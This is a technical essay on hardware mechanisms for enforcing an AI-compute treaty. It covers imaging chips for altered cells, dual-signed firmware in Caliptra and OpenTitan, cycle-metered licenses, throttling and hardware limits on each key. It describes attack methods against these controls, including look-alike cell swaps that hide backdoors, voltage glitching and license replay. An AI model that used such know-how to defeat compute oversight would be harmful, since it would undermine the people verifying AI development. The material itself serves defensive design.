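A 3% sample of a million chips would be 30,000 chips. Whether the authority needs that many depends on what a cheater could do with a few bad chips. Secretly training a large model would take a great many chips, and Petrie's off-switch is meant to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more. A sample of one in a thousand would almost certainly expose fraud on that scale. But Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a powerful model from protected hardware might take only one compromised device, and no affordable sample would find it.

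Mask ROM also does better than fuses under the formula. If someone puts the wrong key in the mask, every chip made from that mask is bad, so n is as large as the production run. With fuses, a cheater can keep n as low as the plan allows.

### How well imaging finds altered chips

The best public test of d comes from *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, which Puschner, Moos and colleagues presented in 2023. They examined four chips from successive generations of manufacturing. The industry labels these generations by a length in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer processes and finer details.

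Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the team could not alter existing chips, so it changed the design files instead. For each chip, one group made ten small changes to the files so that they no longer matched the chip. Some changes involved extra logic cells, the small standard circuits from which designers build a chip, and others replaced one logic cell with another. A second group, which did not know where the changes were, removed silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope. Its software then compared the photographs with the files, cell by cell.

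| Process | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | About 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | About 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | About 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | About 36 hours |

The group found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. The false alarms are manageable because a person can check a few hundred cells by hand. All three misses were replaced cells on the newest chip, the 28-nanometer one. If a cheater needed only one such replacement, that chip's result would put d at roughly 0.5, although six cells are too few for a firm estimate. Puschner and colleagues hoped that cleaner images and better software would eliminate the misses.

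In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same photographs with better software, comparing the positions of vias, the tiny vertical connections that show up as bright dots. They found every original change, including those missed earlier. But they also found pairs of cells with different functions and identical via patterns, including five pairs at 28 nanometers. In most pairs, the two cells perform opposite operations, such as passing a signal on unchanged and inverting it.

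An attacker who chose replacements from these pairs, instead of at random as in the 2023 test, would reduce d almost to zero. A larger sample would not help, because every altered chip would look correct. Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor for a small open-source processor. Replacing two cells at 28 nanometers, or three at 65, made the processor treat all software as having the highest privileges, which they note would let an attacker bypass secure boot. They did not manufacture the altered processor, and an ordinary test of its privilege checks would expose this backdoor. A backdoor that waits for a rare trigger would be harder to find but would need many more replacements.

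One of the pairs is the cell that supplies a constant 1 and the cell that supplies a constant 0, which look identical at 40 nanometers. This pair matters especially because a hardwired key is a string of constants. If designers built the key from these cells, an inspector with this kind of image could not tell A from B. Designers could avoid the problem by encoding the key in wiring that inspectors can see.

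Designers can also stop using the ambiguous cells. At 28 nanometers, excluding all five pairs increased the processor's area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. The authority could reasonably require this exclusion before approving a design. Dorschel and colleagues caution that the cells in each pair are indistinguishable only in the images they had. More expensive microscopy that reveals the chemical treatment of the silicon might distinguish the cells in some pairs.

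Large chips would also take a long time to inspect. Photographing a single layer of the 28-nanometer chip took 36 hours, for an area of just under one square millimeter. An Nvidia H100 covers about 814 square millimeters, so one microscope working at the same speed would need about three and a half years per layer. Baker and colleagues suggest using many microscopes, opening several copies of the chip at different layers, and scanning only the security module. A module of one or two square millimeters would be practical to scan, but inspectors would still have to confirm that it controls the rest of the chip.

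AI chips also use much newer processes, labeled below 7 nanometers, about which little evidence has been published. *SoK* (2026), a survey of two decades of research on reverse-engineering hardware, identifies only four publications on chips with FinFETs, a type of transistor introduced with the 22-nanometer generation around 2012. It lists none on the transistor design that began to replace FinFETs around 2022, and concludes that nobody can properly verify current generations. This may be too strong, since the survey covers published work and intelligence agencies may have better methods, but a treaty cannot depend on methods that the other parties have never seen. Dorschel and colleagues also expect cells to look even more alike as processes shrink.

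X-rays may eventually let inspectors look inside a chip without destroying it. One technique reconstructs a three-dimensional image from the way X-rays scatter. Until recently it could resolve details no smaller than about 15 nanometers (Physics Today, *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*), which is too coarse for the smallest transistors. The record is now 4 nanometers, but reaching it required a particle accelerator, the Swiss Light Source (Paul Scherrer Institute, *New X-ray world record*). Laboratory instruments are far behind. Levine, Alpert and colleagues (2023), in *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*, reconstructed part of a chip made with a much older 130-nanometer process.

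For now, an authority that wants to check its key by imaging has a reason to prefer a separate guarantee processor. The processor's designers could avoid the cells that look alike and use an older manufacturing process, such as 65 nanometers, where inspectors found all the changes in the 2023 test. The older process would make the processor slower and less efficient, and inspectors would still have to confirm that it can stop the AI chip beside it.

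## How a chip checks two signatures on its firmware

In an honestly built chip, a short routine in the boot ROM checks the firmware's signature. Caliptra, a design published by the industry group CHIPS Alliance, uses two signers, called the vendor and the owner. The vendor is the chipmaker, and its signature confirms that the firmware is genuine. The owner's signature ensures that only updates the owner has approved reach the device.

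### A cold boot, step by step

On a cold boot, meaning a start from power-off, Caliptra loads a firmware image that begins with an unsigned section holding the public keys and signatures. A short header follows, then a table of contents, then the code. The code consists of a small first stage and the runtime firmware, which performs most of Caliptra's functions.

Both parties sign only the header. The header contains a hash of the table, and the table contains a hash of each piece of code, so changing one instruction anywhere breaks the chain. This saves time at startup because the chip has fewer signatures to verify. The boot ROM then works through these checks:

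1. Hash the vendor's list of permitted keys and compare the result with the value in the fuses. Confirm that the key in use is on the list and that no fuse has revoked it.
2. Hash the owner's keys and compare the result with the owner's fused value.
3. Hash the header and verify the vendor's signature.
4. Verify the owner's signature.
5. Hash the table of contents and compare the result with the header.
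6. Hash both pieces of code and compare the results with the table.
7. Confirm that the image's security version is at least as high as the chip's anti-rollback counter.

If any check fails, the new firmware does not run and the chip reports a fatal error. Let F be a fused hash, K a party's keys, s its signature, h the header, n the image's security version and c the counter. The subscripts V and O stand for the vendor and the owner. The chip runs the image only if

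H(K_V) = F_V **and** H(K_O) = F_O **and** Verify(K_V, H(h), s_V) **and** Verify(K_O, H(h), s_O) **and** the table and code match their hashes **and** n ≥ c

CHIPS Alliance's two documents differ slightly on what each party signs. In the main specification, the owner's signature also covers a field with the owner's dates for the chip's certificates. In the boot ROM specification, both parties sign the same header hash. Either way, both signatures cover the same code.

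An operator with physical access to the chip could try to make a failed signature check pass by disturbing the voltage at the moment of comparison, which engineers call glitching. CHIPS Alliance tells chipmakers to make critical decisions redundantly. Its boot ROM reports the result of one signature check as either of two 32-bit patterns that differ in every bit, so flipping a single bit cannot turn a failure into a success. The design does not try to stop attackers who open the chip's package.

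### The authority in the owner's place

The factory could give the authority a veto by writing the hash of the authority's key, A, into the owner's slot. The formula stays the same except that A replaces O, and the boot ROM needs no new code.

Suppose the two parties have approved version 8, and the chipmaker wants to release version 9, which no longer counts 8-bit arithmetic. The authority refuses to sign. If the chipmaker leaves the authority's signature blank, step 4 fails. If it copies the authority's signature from version 8, step 4 fails again, because version 9 has a different header. If it signs with a new key of its own, B, step 2 fails because the hash of B does not match the fuses.

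This last defense depends on the owner's fuse, which the specification makes optional. If the fuse is empty, the chip skips the comparison in step 2, so the chipmaker can supply key B in the image, sign with it and pass every check. Two valid signatures would then not prove that two separate parties had signed. The chip's attestation would list B, so an outsider could notice the substitution, but only after version 9 was running.

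The authority's hash therefore has to be in the silicon, either in fuses or in the wiring, before the chip reaches the operator. Caliptra's designers expected the owner's hash to be written later, in the field, and left each chipmaker to decide who may write it. Once the right hash is in place, replacing it is practically impossible. A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but never back, and about half the bits in a 384-bit hash are already ones. A substitute key's hash would need ones in all of those roughly 192 places, and the chance of that for a random key is about 1 in 2^192. Someone could still sabotage the chip by burning extra bits, which would make it reject everyone's firmware.

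The path that the owner's hash takes from the fuses to the check also matters. Caliptra receives the hash from the surrounding chip, and the boot ROM also accepts a command that installs one. If the chipmaker can change the code that supplies the hash, it can supply the hash of B instead. For chips seeking US government certification of their cryptography, CHIPS Alliance requires a hardware circuit to copy the vendor's hash directly from the fuses. The owner's hash is not on the list of values that this circuit must copy. A treaty standard should add it to the list and disable the command.

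Giving the owner's slot to the authority also takes it away from the operator. A cloud company uses its key to keep out firmware it has not approved, including any that a thief has signed with the chipmaker's stolen key. The company would have good reason to object to losing this protection.

A third slot would solve the problem. It would hold another hash, and the firmware image would carry another set of keys and signatures, adding about 7.4 kilobytes at Caliptra's sizes. The operator could then veto new firmware, but the authority would lose little because the operator can already decline to install an update. The operator's hash should be replaceable when the chip is sold, while the authority's should stay. However, a third slot would need a new boot ROM and therefore new chips. The change would also need to go into the standard, because CHIPS Alliance intends chipmakers to adopt its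 code without modification.

### The rest of the chip's firmware

The two signatures cover Caliptra's own firmware. The code that counts operations or sets the clock speed will probably run elsewhere on the chip, and what protects it depends on how the chipmaker has installed Caliptra.

In passive mode, Caliptra mainly keeps records. Each piece of the chip's firmware checks the next piece, sends Caliptra a hash of that piece and then starts it. An outsider can later ask Caliptra for a signed report of these hashes. But the chipmaker's code controls what runs, so signing Caliptra's firmware gives the authority no veto over the code that counts operations.

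In subsystem mode, Caliptra loads a manifest, a signed file that lists the hashes of the chip's other firmware. It checks the manifest with keys from its own image, hashes each piece of firmware and compares the result with the list. If they match, Caliptra switches on a signal that allows the code to run. If the manifest also needs the authority's signature, the authority can extend its veto to the whole chip. The chipmaker still has to design each processor so that it cannot start without the signal. CHIPS Alliance only makes recommendations for circuits outside the Caliptra block, so the authority would have to inspect the signal's connections to the processors in each chip design.

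### Updates without a reboot

Restarting thousands of chips in the middle of a training run is expensive, so Caliptra can replace its runtime firmware while the rest of the chip keeps working. CHIPS Alliance calls this a hitless update. The boot ROM repeats all the checks on the new image, including the checks of both parties' signatures. If the image fails, the chip continues with the old firmware and reports a less serious error.

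Only the runtime firmware may change in this way. The boot ROM compares several values with those it saved at the last cold boot, and rejects the update if any of them is different:

- the hash of the owner's public keys;
- the position of the vendor's active keys in its list of permitted keys;
- the hash of the first-stage code.

The first stage must stay the same because the chip derives part of its identity from it. Deriving a new identity would require private keys that the chip erases during startup, and keeping those keys available would weaken the chip's security.

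With the authority in the owner's slot, nobody could switch the chip to another authority key while it was running. Even if the owner fuse is empty, the key from the last cold boot applies until the next one. This protection is weak because the operator can restart the chip at any time. The operator also has to save the new image to permanent storage, or the chip will return to the old version at its next restart.

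### A log of the versions that have run

Both parties may approve a version and later find a flaw in it. Suppose version 8 has a loophole that version 9 closes. A report that a chip is now running version 9 does not show whether the chip ran version 8 an hour ago.

Caliptra records the sequence in measurement registers, which are small memories that firmware can add to but not overwrite. When a new version with hash m starts, the chip replaces the register's value r with

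r_new = H(r_old ‖ m)

where ‖ means joining the two values end to end. A chip that went from version 7 to 8 to 9 has the value H(H(H(0 ‖ m7) ‖ m8) ‖ m9). One that went straight from 7 to 9 has H(H(0 ‖ m7) ‖ m9), a completely different number.

The register contains only the final number, so the operator also keeps an ordinary log of the versions. An inspector sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip returns a signed report that includes the register's value. The inspector then repeats the calculation from the log. If the operator has deleted version 8 from the log, the result will not match the register's value. Nobody needs to protect the log, because any false entry also changes the result.

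Version 8 cannot hide its presence in the register, even if it is malicious, but it could falsify the records about the rest of the chip that Caliptra keeps in ordinary memory. An inspector who finds version 8 in the log should therefore distrust those records until the next cold boot.

For other components, Caliptra also counts resets. In CHIPS Alliance's example, a component starts with firmware A, resets once, changes to B and resets twice more. The log needs only two entries, A at count 0 and B at count 2. From these and the final count of 4, the inspector can reconstruct the sequence as A, A, B, B, B.

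A cold boot clears the registers, so an operator could run version 8 overnight, switch off the chip and start version 9 in the morning, and the log would show only version 9. To detect this, the authority could collect reports at intervals shorter than the time a violation would take, or require a permanent count of cold boots. It would also have to treat a missing report as a warning sign, since the operator controls the network connection.

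### Two signatures in sequence

OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips, also has two signers, but each signs a different boot stage. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* calls them the Silicon Creator, whose keys go into the device during manufacture, and the Silicon Owner, a role that can pass to someone else when the device is sold.

The boot ROM checks the Creator's signature on the first updatable stage, called ROM_EXT. ROM_EXT then checks the Owner's signature on the next stage, and the Owner's code runs from there. The Owner cannot alter ROM_EXT, so a later buyer has to trust the Creator but not the previous owners.

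The Owner's signature protects the device only if the ROM_EXT code checks it properly. If the chipmaker had the Creator role and the authority had the Owner role, the chipmaker could sign a new ROM_EXT that ignores the authority's key. The device would include a measurement of the new ROM_EXT in its certificates, so an outsider could detect the change, but the authority could not block it. In Caliptra, by contrast, the unchangeable boot ROM checks both signatures on one image.

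Reversing the order would give the authority much more power. It would sign the first stage, which could limit everything the chipmaker's later code does. But the authority would have to write or commission low-level code for another company's chip, and it could remove the check on the chipmaker's signature without the chipmaker's agreement.

| Arrangement | What the chipmaker can change alone | What the authority can change alone |
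|---|---|---|
| Both sign one image | Nothing | Nothing |
| Chipmaker signs the first stage, authority the second | The first stage, including the check on the authority's signature | The second stage and any code it starts |
| Authority signs the first stage, chipmaker the second | The second stage and any code it starts, within limits set by the first | The first stage, including the check on the chipmaker's signature |

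A chip could combine both methods. The chipmaker and the authority would both sign the first stage, which would check later stages against the operator's key. The operator would keep control of its own software but would have no veto over the code that enforces the treaty. This suits a treaty better than requiring a third signature on every image, as long as the operator's code cannot interfere with the first stage's rules.

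### Choosing the signature algorithm

Each party in Caliptra provides two signatures made with different algorithms, and all four must be valid, so a forger has to break both algorithms. One is always ECDSA, which is based on elliptic curves and which a large quantum computer could break. The other is a post-quantum algorithm, designed to withstand such a computer. The chip's fuses select either ML-DSA, which is based on lattices, or LMS, which is based on hash functions.

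OpenTitan uses a similar pair of signature algorithms for its first stage, ECDSA and ML-DSA, although a setting in the chip's one-time-programmable memory can turn off the ML-DSA check. The chip's owners may choose either algorithm or both for the second stage.

The pairing became more important on December 5, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found mathematical flaws in some of the methods that secure the internet. The flaws do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, and the companies said the public faces no immediate threat.

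The statement did not name the algorithms. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using elliptic curves or RSA, another older method. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), a collection of reactions, includes his advice. The advice is a precaution and does not prove that anyone can forge an ECDSA signature.

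Giving a new chip an unchangeable authority key that uses only ECDSA would be reckless. The fuses contain only a hash of the public key, but every firmware image carries the key itself. If someone learned to calculate an ECDSA private key from the public one, they could sign as the authority for every chip made with that key. Spare ECDSA keys would fail for the same reason, and no update could add a new algorithm to the boot ROM. A chip that also required an ML-DSA or LMS signature would still be protected.

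*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that on December 2 the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography and to make their algorithms replaceable. The algorithms in a boot ROM cannot be replaced, so the nearest equivalent is to build in two unrelated ones from the start and require both.

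Post-quantum algorithms can fail as well. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. Researchers using an AI model found the attack in July. No production system was affected. HAWK and ML-DSA are both based on lattices but rely on different problems, so the attack is a reason for caution about newer schemes, not evidence against ML-DSA.

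LMS has an advantage for a key that must last as long as the chip, because the boot check already depends on hash functions to connect the header to the code, so LMS adds little that could fail separately. But each LMS key can sign only a limited number of times. With Caliptra's settings the limit is 2^15, or 32,768, which would be enough for one firmware release a day for almost 90 years, but not for a separate license for each of 100,000 chips.

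An LMS signer must never use the same one-time part of its key twice, because a repeat can let an attacker forge signatures. Restoring an old backup could cause such a repeat. Caliptra lets the chipmaker spread its signing across 32 LMS keys and recommends creating them on secure devices in different places. The owner's slot has only one LMS key, so an authority using that slot could not give each of its offices its own.

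### Use in AI chips

Engineers from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia contributed to Caliptra's specification, which covers graphics processors and other accelerators as well as ordinary processors. Their involvement makes adoption plausible but doesn't show that any particular AI chip contains Caliptra. A chip that contains it could still leave the owner's fuse empty or use passive mode, and in either case an outside body would have no veto over the firmware that matters.

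The circuit description and the code are public, so the authority could hire its own auditors to examine them. The auditors would also need access to each chipmaker's private design, because the CHIPS Alliance specification does not cover the physical layout, the foundry's components or the setup of finished chips. An audit of the public code would not reveal a wrongly connected fuse. The specification is also still changing. Revision 2.1 contains a note that its list of fuses needs updating for the current generation, and the authority would want that list settled before approving a design.

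## How a chip checks a license or policy signed by the authority

The signature checks at startup determine which firmware a chip runs, but approved firmware could then run for years unless the chip also needs licenses. Petrie's 2024 firmware design, Offline Licensing, describes how a chip would check these licenses. The steps would be the same whether a national regulator or an international authority signed the licenses.

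### What the chip checks

A license in Petrie's design is a small signed file with three fields: the identity of one chip, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that synchronize the chip's circuits.

Suppose the authority sends chip 4711 its license number 12, worth 10^15 cycles. After secure boot, the firmware works through these steps:

1. Compare the identity in the license with the chip's own. A copy of the file on chip 4712 fails.
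2. Compare the license number with the highest number used so far. If that is 11, license 12 passes.
3. Check that the allowance is reasonable. A negative number, for example, might turn into a huge positive one in the chip's arithmetic.
4. Verify the signature with the authority's public key, which is part of the chipmaker-signed firmware. If the operator has changed 10^15 to 10^18, this step fails.
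5. Record license 12 as used, then add 10^15 to the meter.
6. Subtract cycles from the meter as the chip works. At zero, halt and look for another license.

If the chip finds no unused license in its memory, it requests one and does not compute anything until the license arrives. In step 5, the chip marks the license as used before it fills the meter. If it filled the meter first, an operator who could block the write to memory would have a license that the chip never marked as used.

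A chip can receive a license without an internet connection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that someone could carry the license on a physical drive to an isolated chip, and that renewal could depend on reports of the chip's activity or location. Petrie suggests that the regulator sign the licenses and the chipmaker's servers distribute them. The chipmaker then could not forge a license, but it could fail to deliver one, so a treaty should also let operators collect licenses directly from the authority.

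Intel's On Demand program already sells similar licenses, which unlock extra functions on a processor. According to the Linux kernel's documentation, the customer loads a signed activation file, and the processor's hardware validates it with a key certificate loaded earlier. But Intel's licenses add features to a working processor, whereas Petrie's chip does nothing without a license.

### How long a license lasts

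At a clock speed of 1.8 GHz, or 1.8 billion cycles per second, the example license lasts

10^15 ÷ (1.8 × 10^9) ≈ 556,000 seconds ≈ 6.4 days

A chip running all year would need about 57 licenses. A fleet of 100,000 chips would need about 5.7 million a year, or 11 a minute. Restarts add to this, because a chip loses any unused allowance when it loses power. One restart a month, at a random moment, would waste about six licenses per chip each year.

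At this rate, an LMS key with Caliptra's settings would run out of signatures in about two days. The authority could use a different algorithm, or arrange the fleet's licenses in a tree of hashes and sign only the top hash. Each chip would then receive its license and the about 17 hashes that connect it to the signed hash.

Petrie and Aarne put an H100's peak speed at 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. At that speed, licenses of this size, one for each of 100,000 chips, would allow about 1.1 × 10^26 operations, more than the limit of 10^26 in the earlier treaty example. Such licenses can cut off an operator within days, but they cannot cap the computing used in a single training run. A cap would require much smaller licenses or firmware that adds up the work of many chips.

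Petrie counts clock cycles because every AI chip can track them and because they correspond closely to hours of use. The clock also runs during every kind of arithmetic, so users can't avoid metering by switching to 8-bit numbers. But an idle chip uses up its allowance as fast as a busy one if its clock keeps running.

Other meters could target particular uses. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists energy, arithmetic operations, memory transfers and data sent between chips. The last is a sign of training spread over many chips. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for most of these quantities. But chipmakers built such counters for debugging, and users can reset them, so a licensing meter would need protection from the operator. Petrie would also compare several readings and cancel the remaining allowance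 if they disagreed.

### Preventing reuse

The check on the license number is only as reliable as the memory that stores the highest number used. An operator with the right equipment can rewrite ordinary flash memory. Having the chip sign its own record does not solve this. The operator could copy the memory when the highest number is 11, use license 12, and then restore the copy. The old record still has a valid signature, so the chip would accept license 12 again.

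Fuses are safer, and the chip could burn one for each license. But Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. At 57 licenses a year, 100 bits would last about 21 months. To make them last five years, each license would have to cover at least 18 days, and these longer licenses would delay a cutoff by the authority.

Petrie's other method needs no permanent record of used licenses. Each time the chip starts, it generates a random number and includes it in a request. The operator forwards the request to the authority, which signs a license containing the same number. The next request has a different number, so the old license no longer matches. This method relies more on communication with the authority. After a power failure at a large data center, 100,000 chips might send requests at once, and none could work until the authority replied.

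| | Stored license number | Fresh random number |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Permanent, and the operator must not be able to rewrite it | None that outlasts a power cut |
| Communication | One way, and licenses can arrive in advance | Both ways, with a reply to each request |
| After a restart | The chip can begin its next stored license | The chip waits for the authority |
| Main weakness | Restoring an old copy of the memory | Random numbers that an attacker can predict or repeat |

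For isolated data centers, Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. Licenses could come in without any secrets going out. A diode works with stored license numbers but not with random numbers, because the chip would have to send those out. Operators with sensitive work would therefore probably prefer stored numbers, and should have to show that the memory holding them is secure.

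### Stockpiling and the problem of time

An operator can also save licenses instead of reusing them. Suppose a company receives a year of licenses for 100,000 chips but runs only half of the chips. If the authority then stops issuing licenses, the company can run the other 50,000 chips for another year on the saved licenses, which are genuine and still valid.

An expiration date would solve the problem if the chip had a reliable clock. The clock has to keep running while the chip is off, which requires a battery that the operator cannot reach. The operator might also be able to slow the clock by changing the temperature or the power supply. O'Gara and colleagues suggest correcting for temperature and pressure, and possibly deleting the chip's licensing keys if the sensors give abnormal readings. They treat such clocks as a subject for research.

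Counting cycles avoids these difficulties because an operator who slows the clock also slows the chip. The meter therefore measures work well, but the chip cannot use it to determine how many months have passed since the authority signed the license.

If chips have no trustworthy clock, the authority has to limit how many licenses each one holds. Petrie would have the authority issue more only after it receives an attestation that the chip has used its earlier licenses. If no chip ever had more than two unused licenses, the largest stockpile would last about 13 days. Random numbers make stockpiling even harder, because the authority sees each request and the allowance disappears when the chip loses power.

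### Embedded security blocks

In the 2024 design, one piece of firmware determines whether the chip may work, so a single successful attack can unlock the whole chip. Petrie's 2025 off-switch avoids this by spreading the decision across thousands of hardwired circuits, which he calls security blocks. Each controls a simple operation, such as adding numbers or routing data.

When the power comes on, every block has an allowance of zero. Each block generates a 128-bit random number and waits for a license that contains that number. If the license's signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance, then subtracts one for each operation it performs. At zero it stops, and the chip's calculations go wrong. Starting from zero leaves no stored allowance to tamper with, but a restarted chip is useless until the authority sends a new license.

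An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Glitching might make one block skip its check, but the attacker would need it to work thousands of times. Petrie would vary the timing of the checks so that one disturbance could not defeat them all. He is mainly concerned with an attack by a secret billion-dollar project outside any government. He treats an open attack by a state as a harder case, though it may matter more for a treaty.

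Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures, so Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up 0.5% of the die. Issuing the licenses looks harder than fitting the blocks on the chip, because every block has its own random number and so needs its own license. At two licenses per block per day, a rate Petrie uses in one calculation, 100,000 chips would need 2 billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 signatures a second.

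Petrie estimates that a chip would send about 10 kilobytes of random numbers per request. That is too low for 10,000 blocks, which would need 160 kilobytes at 16 bytes each. Either amount is small, but an isolated data center might object because nobody can tell by looking at random numbers whether they contain hidden data.

The main version of the block relies on ECDSA, the elliptic-curve algorithm now under suspicion. Petrie already recommended adding blocks that use other methods, including some that can withstand attack by a quantum computer. One variant uses secret keys shared between the chip and the license issuer. This works poorly for two parties that distrust each other, because a factory that writes the secrets into the chip could keep copies and issue licenses itself.

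Another variant uses no cryptography. Each block and the authority share 10,000 secret bits, and a license has to reveal the 50 bits that the block selects. After 100 licenses, an eavesdropper could know half of the bits and would have to guess about 25 for the next license. Petrie estimates that this would take about a year at one guess per second. An attacker who could keep requesting new selections until one had fewer unknown bits would need less time.

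This design still exists only on paper. Ansari classifies embedded off-switches as needing research and development, and points out that blocks scattered across a chip have no single boundary that a tamper-proof case could protect. A faulty block could also stop lawful work, so chipmakers would want extensive testing before adding thousands of blocks to a chip.

### Policy files

The authority writes each license for a single chip, which uses it up, but one policy file can apply to millions of chips for months.

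The file provides numbers and lists for rules that the firmware already contains. It could set the largest permitted training run, limit how many chips may work together, or list the hashes of approved models. It cannot ban a training method that the firmware cannot recognize.

Petrie and Aarne give an example with two such numbers. The chips halt when a run reaches 10^26 operations, and outside data must wait three months before entering a new run. The wait keeps a developer from saving a half-trained model and immediately continuing it as a "new" run. Reaching 10^27 operations would take ten runs with nine waits between them, or at least 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count ten restarts and get 30 months.) If these numbers were set in a policy file, the authority could change either one without new firmware.

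The chip also has to know that a policy suits its firmware. One way is for the authority to sign the two together. If m is the hash of the firmware and p is the policy file, the signature is

s = Sign(authority's private key, H(m ‖ p))

At startup, the chip hashes its installed firmware, appends the hash to the policy file and checks the authority's signature over both. A policy signed for firmware version 8 therefore fails on version 9. If the boot ROM makes this check, the policy signature also works as a countersignature on the firmware, because version 9 cannot start until the authority has signed a policy for it. If the firmware makes the check, the chipmaker can remove the check in the next release.

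The authority could instead approve a policy for a range of firmware versions. Small fixes would then need no new policy, but the authority would rely on each new version to interpret the file in the same way. Suppose version 8 reads a limit of 1,000 as the number of chips in a cluster, and version 9 reads it as the number of racks. With 72 chips in a rack, the limit would rise from 1,000 chips to 72,000. Both signatures would still be valid, and an attestation would show the correct policy and an approved firmware version.

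To ensure that the chip applies a policy as the authority intended, the policy file should state its units and format, and the firmware should reject any field it does not recognize. The chip should report both the policy's hash and the limits it is actually applying. Before signing a policy, the authority should try it on test chips with exactly the same firmware as the chips that will receive it.

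A policy file still works after a chip has loaded it, so an operator might reload an old one with looser limits. To prevent this, the authority could put the current policy's number in each license, much as Petrie and Aarne propose including a minimum firmware version. Aarne and Petrie propose that each signed set of rules expire after a set period, such as three months, but the chip would again need a trustworthy clock.

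### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

A license or policy can also set how fast a chip runs. Ansari describes a licensing scheme from RAND in which a chip's performance falls to 1% of normal when its license expires. A fleet of 100,000 chips with expired licenses would do the work of 1,000 licensed ones.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and two Princeton colleagues, 2026) proposes finer control through four adjustments to a chip's memory system, each with several settings. Three affect the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that the whole chip shares. The fourth limits access to the small, fast memory inside each group of processing units.

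The adjustments were tested on language models in a simulator set up to resemble an Nvidia A100. A model first processes the whole prompt at once and then writes its answer piece by piece, and the two stages use memory differently. The table shows how much performance each stage lost at the strongest setting.

| Adjustment | Loss while processing the prompt | Loss while writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
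| Cache cut to one-eighth of its size | 80% | 3% |
| Cache delay made eight times longer | 3% | 80% |
| Cache response rate cut to one-eighth | 66% | 19% |
| Access to the fast local memory cut to one-eighth | 63% | 17% |

A chip would therefore need at least two of the adjustments to slow both stages substantially. Most pairs had less effect together than multiplying their separate losses would suggest.

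Six ordinary programs, for tasks such as graphics and scientific computing, generally slowed much less than the language models. The exception was a physics simulation that also depends on the fast local memory. This selectivity would help an authority restrict AI work without shutting down a hospital's or a weather service's computing. Switching off processing units, by contrast, slowed nearly everything.

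Each adjustment adds little hardware, at most about 10,700 one-bit storage elements. Performance settled at its new level within about 5,000 to 80,000 cycles. At the A100's 1.41 GHz, 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds, far less than the roughly 50 milliseconds that Ma and Forzani give as the longest delay.

These results come from simulations of running finished models, but a treaty would probably be more concerned with training. Training also involves large matrix multiplications, like those used to process a prompt. The cache-size limit might therefore work there too, but Ma and Forzani did not test it.

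They also don't specify who gives the command to slow down, only that the chip must verify it cryptographically. A license could carry the command in three extra bits, which are enough to choose among eight settings. The authority could then slow an operator's chips if its reports were late and restore full speed with the next license.

Even after an 80% cut, 100,000 chips have the computing power of 20,000. A training run that would have taken 30 days takes 150, which gives the authority time to investigate but does not prevent the run. The memory adjustments leave the chip's main clock at full speed, so a license for 10^15 cycles still runs out after 6.4 days, and the chip does only a fifth of its usual work in that time.

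## Limits in hardware on what each key can command

An authority that can set a chip's speed could set it to zero unless something prevents this. The command would pass a signature check, which verifies only who approved it, so the chip also needs a rule about which commands each signer may give.

A chip can have a fixed list of the commands that the authority's key may give. If permanent shutdown is not on the list, a signed order to shut down every chip in a rival country for good has no effect, even if thieves have stolen the key or one government has gained control of the authority. But the list protects the chip's owner only if the signers cannot edit it. The chipmaker can rewrite a list in firmware that it signs alone, and the two parties can agree to rewrite a list in firmware that they sign together. To bind them both, the list has to be in the boot ROM or the chip's wiring.

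### Which commands each signer should have

The table shows one reasonable allocation for a chip that needs both signatures on its firmware and a license from the authority.

| Command | Chipmaker alone (V) | Authority alone (A) | Both together | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run new firmware | No | No | Yes | Firmware can rewrite any rule that is not in the hardware |
| Change a policy | No | Within set bounds | Within wider bounds fixed in hardware | Limits need frequent adjustment, but an extreme value could amount to a ban |
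| Extend a license | No | Up to a maximum | Up to the same maximum | The chipmaker could otherwise free chips that the authority wants to stop, and a maximum limits what a thief gains from one signature |
| Lower the permitted speed | No | Down to a floor | Down to the same floor | The authority needs a mild response to violations, and the owner needs protection from an extreme one |
| Raise the minimum firmware version | No | No | Up to the version now running | Nobody can lower the counter again, and too high a number would make the chip reject all existing firmware |
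| Replace a root key | Its own, with a built-in spare | Its own, with a built-in spare | No keys from outside | A party should not need the other's permission to drop a stolen key |
| Open debug access | No | No | Only after the chip erases its data and keys | Debug tools can get around every other check |
| Read the operator's data | No | No | No | Operators with secret work would refuse the chip |
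| Disable permanently | No | No | No | A lock also stops the chip, and the signers can reverse it |

Jointly signed firmware can block a command from one party acting alone. A limit on both parties together has to be fixed in hardware, because they could otherwise sign new firmware that removes it. The fixed part can be fairly small. It has to contain the root keys, the outer bounds on policies, licenses and speed, the limit on the version counter, and the conditions for debug access. It also has to leave out the two commands that nobody may give.

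To switch root keys, each party would sign the change with the spare key, which it keeps offline, so that a thief with only the current key could not use up the spares.

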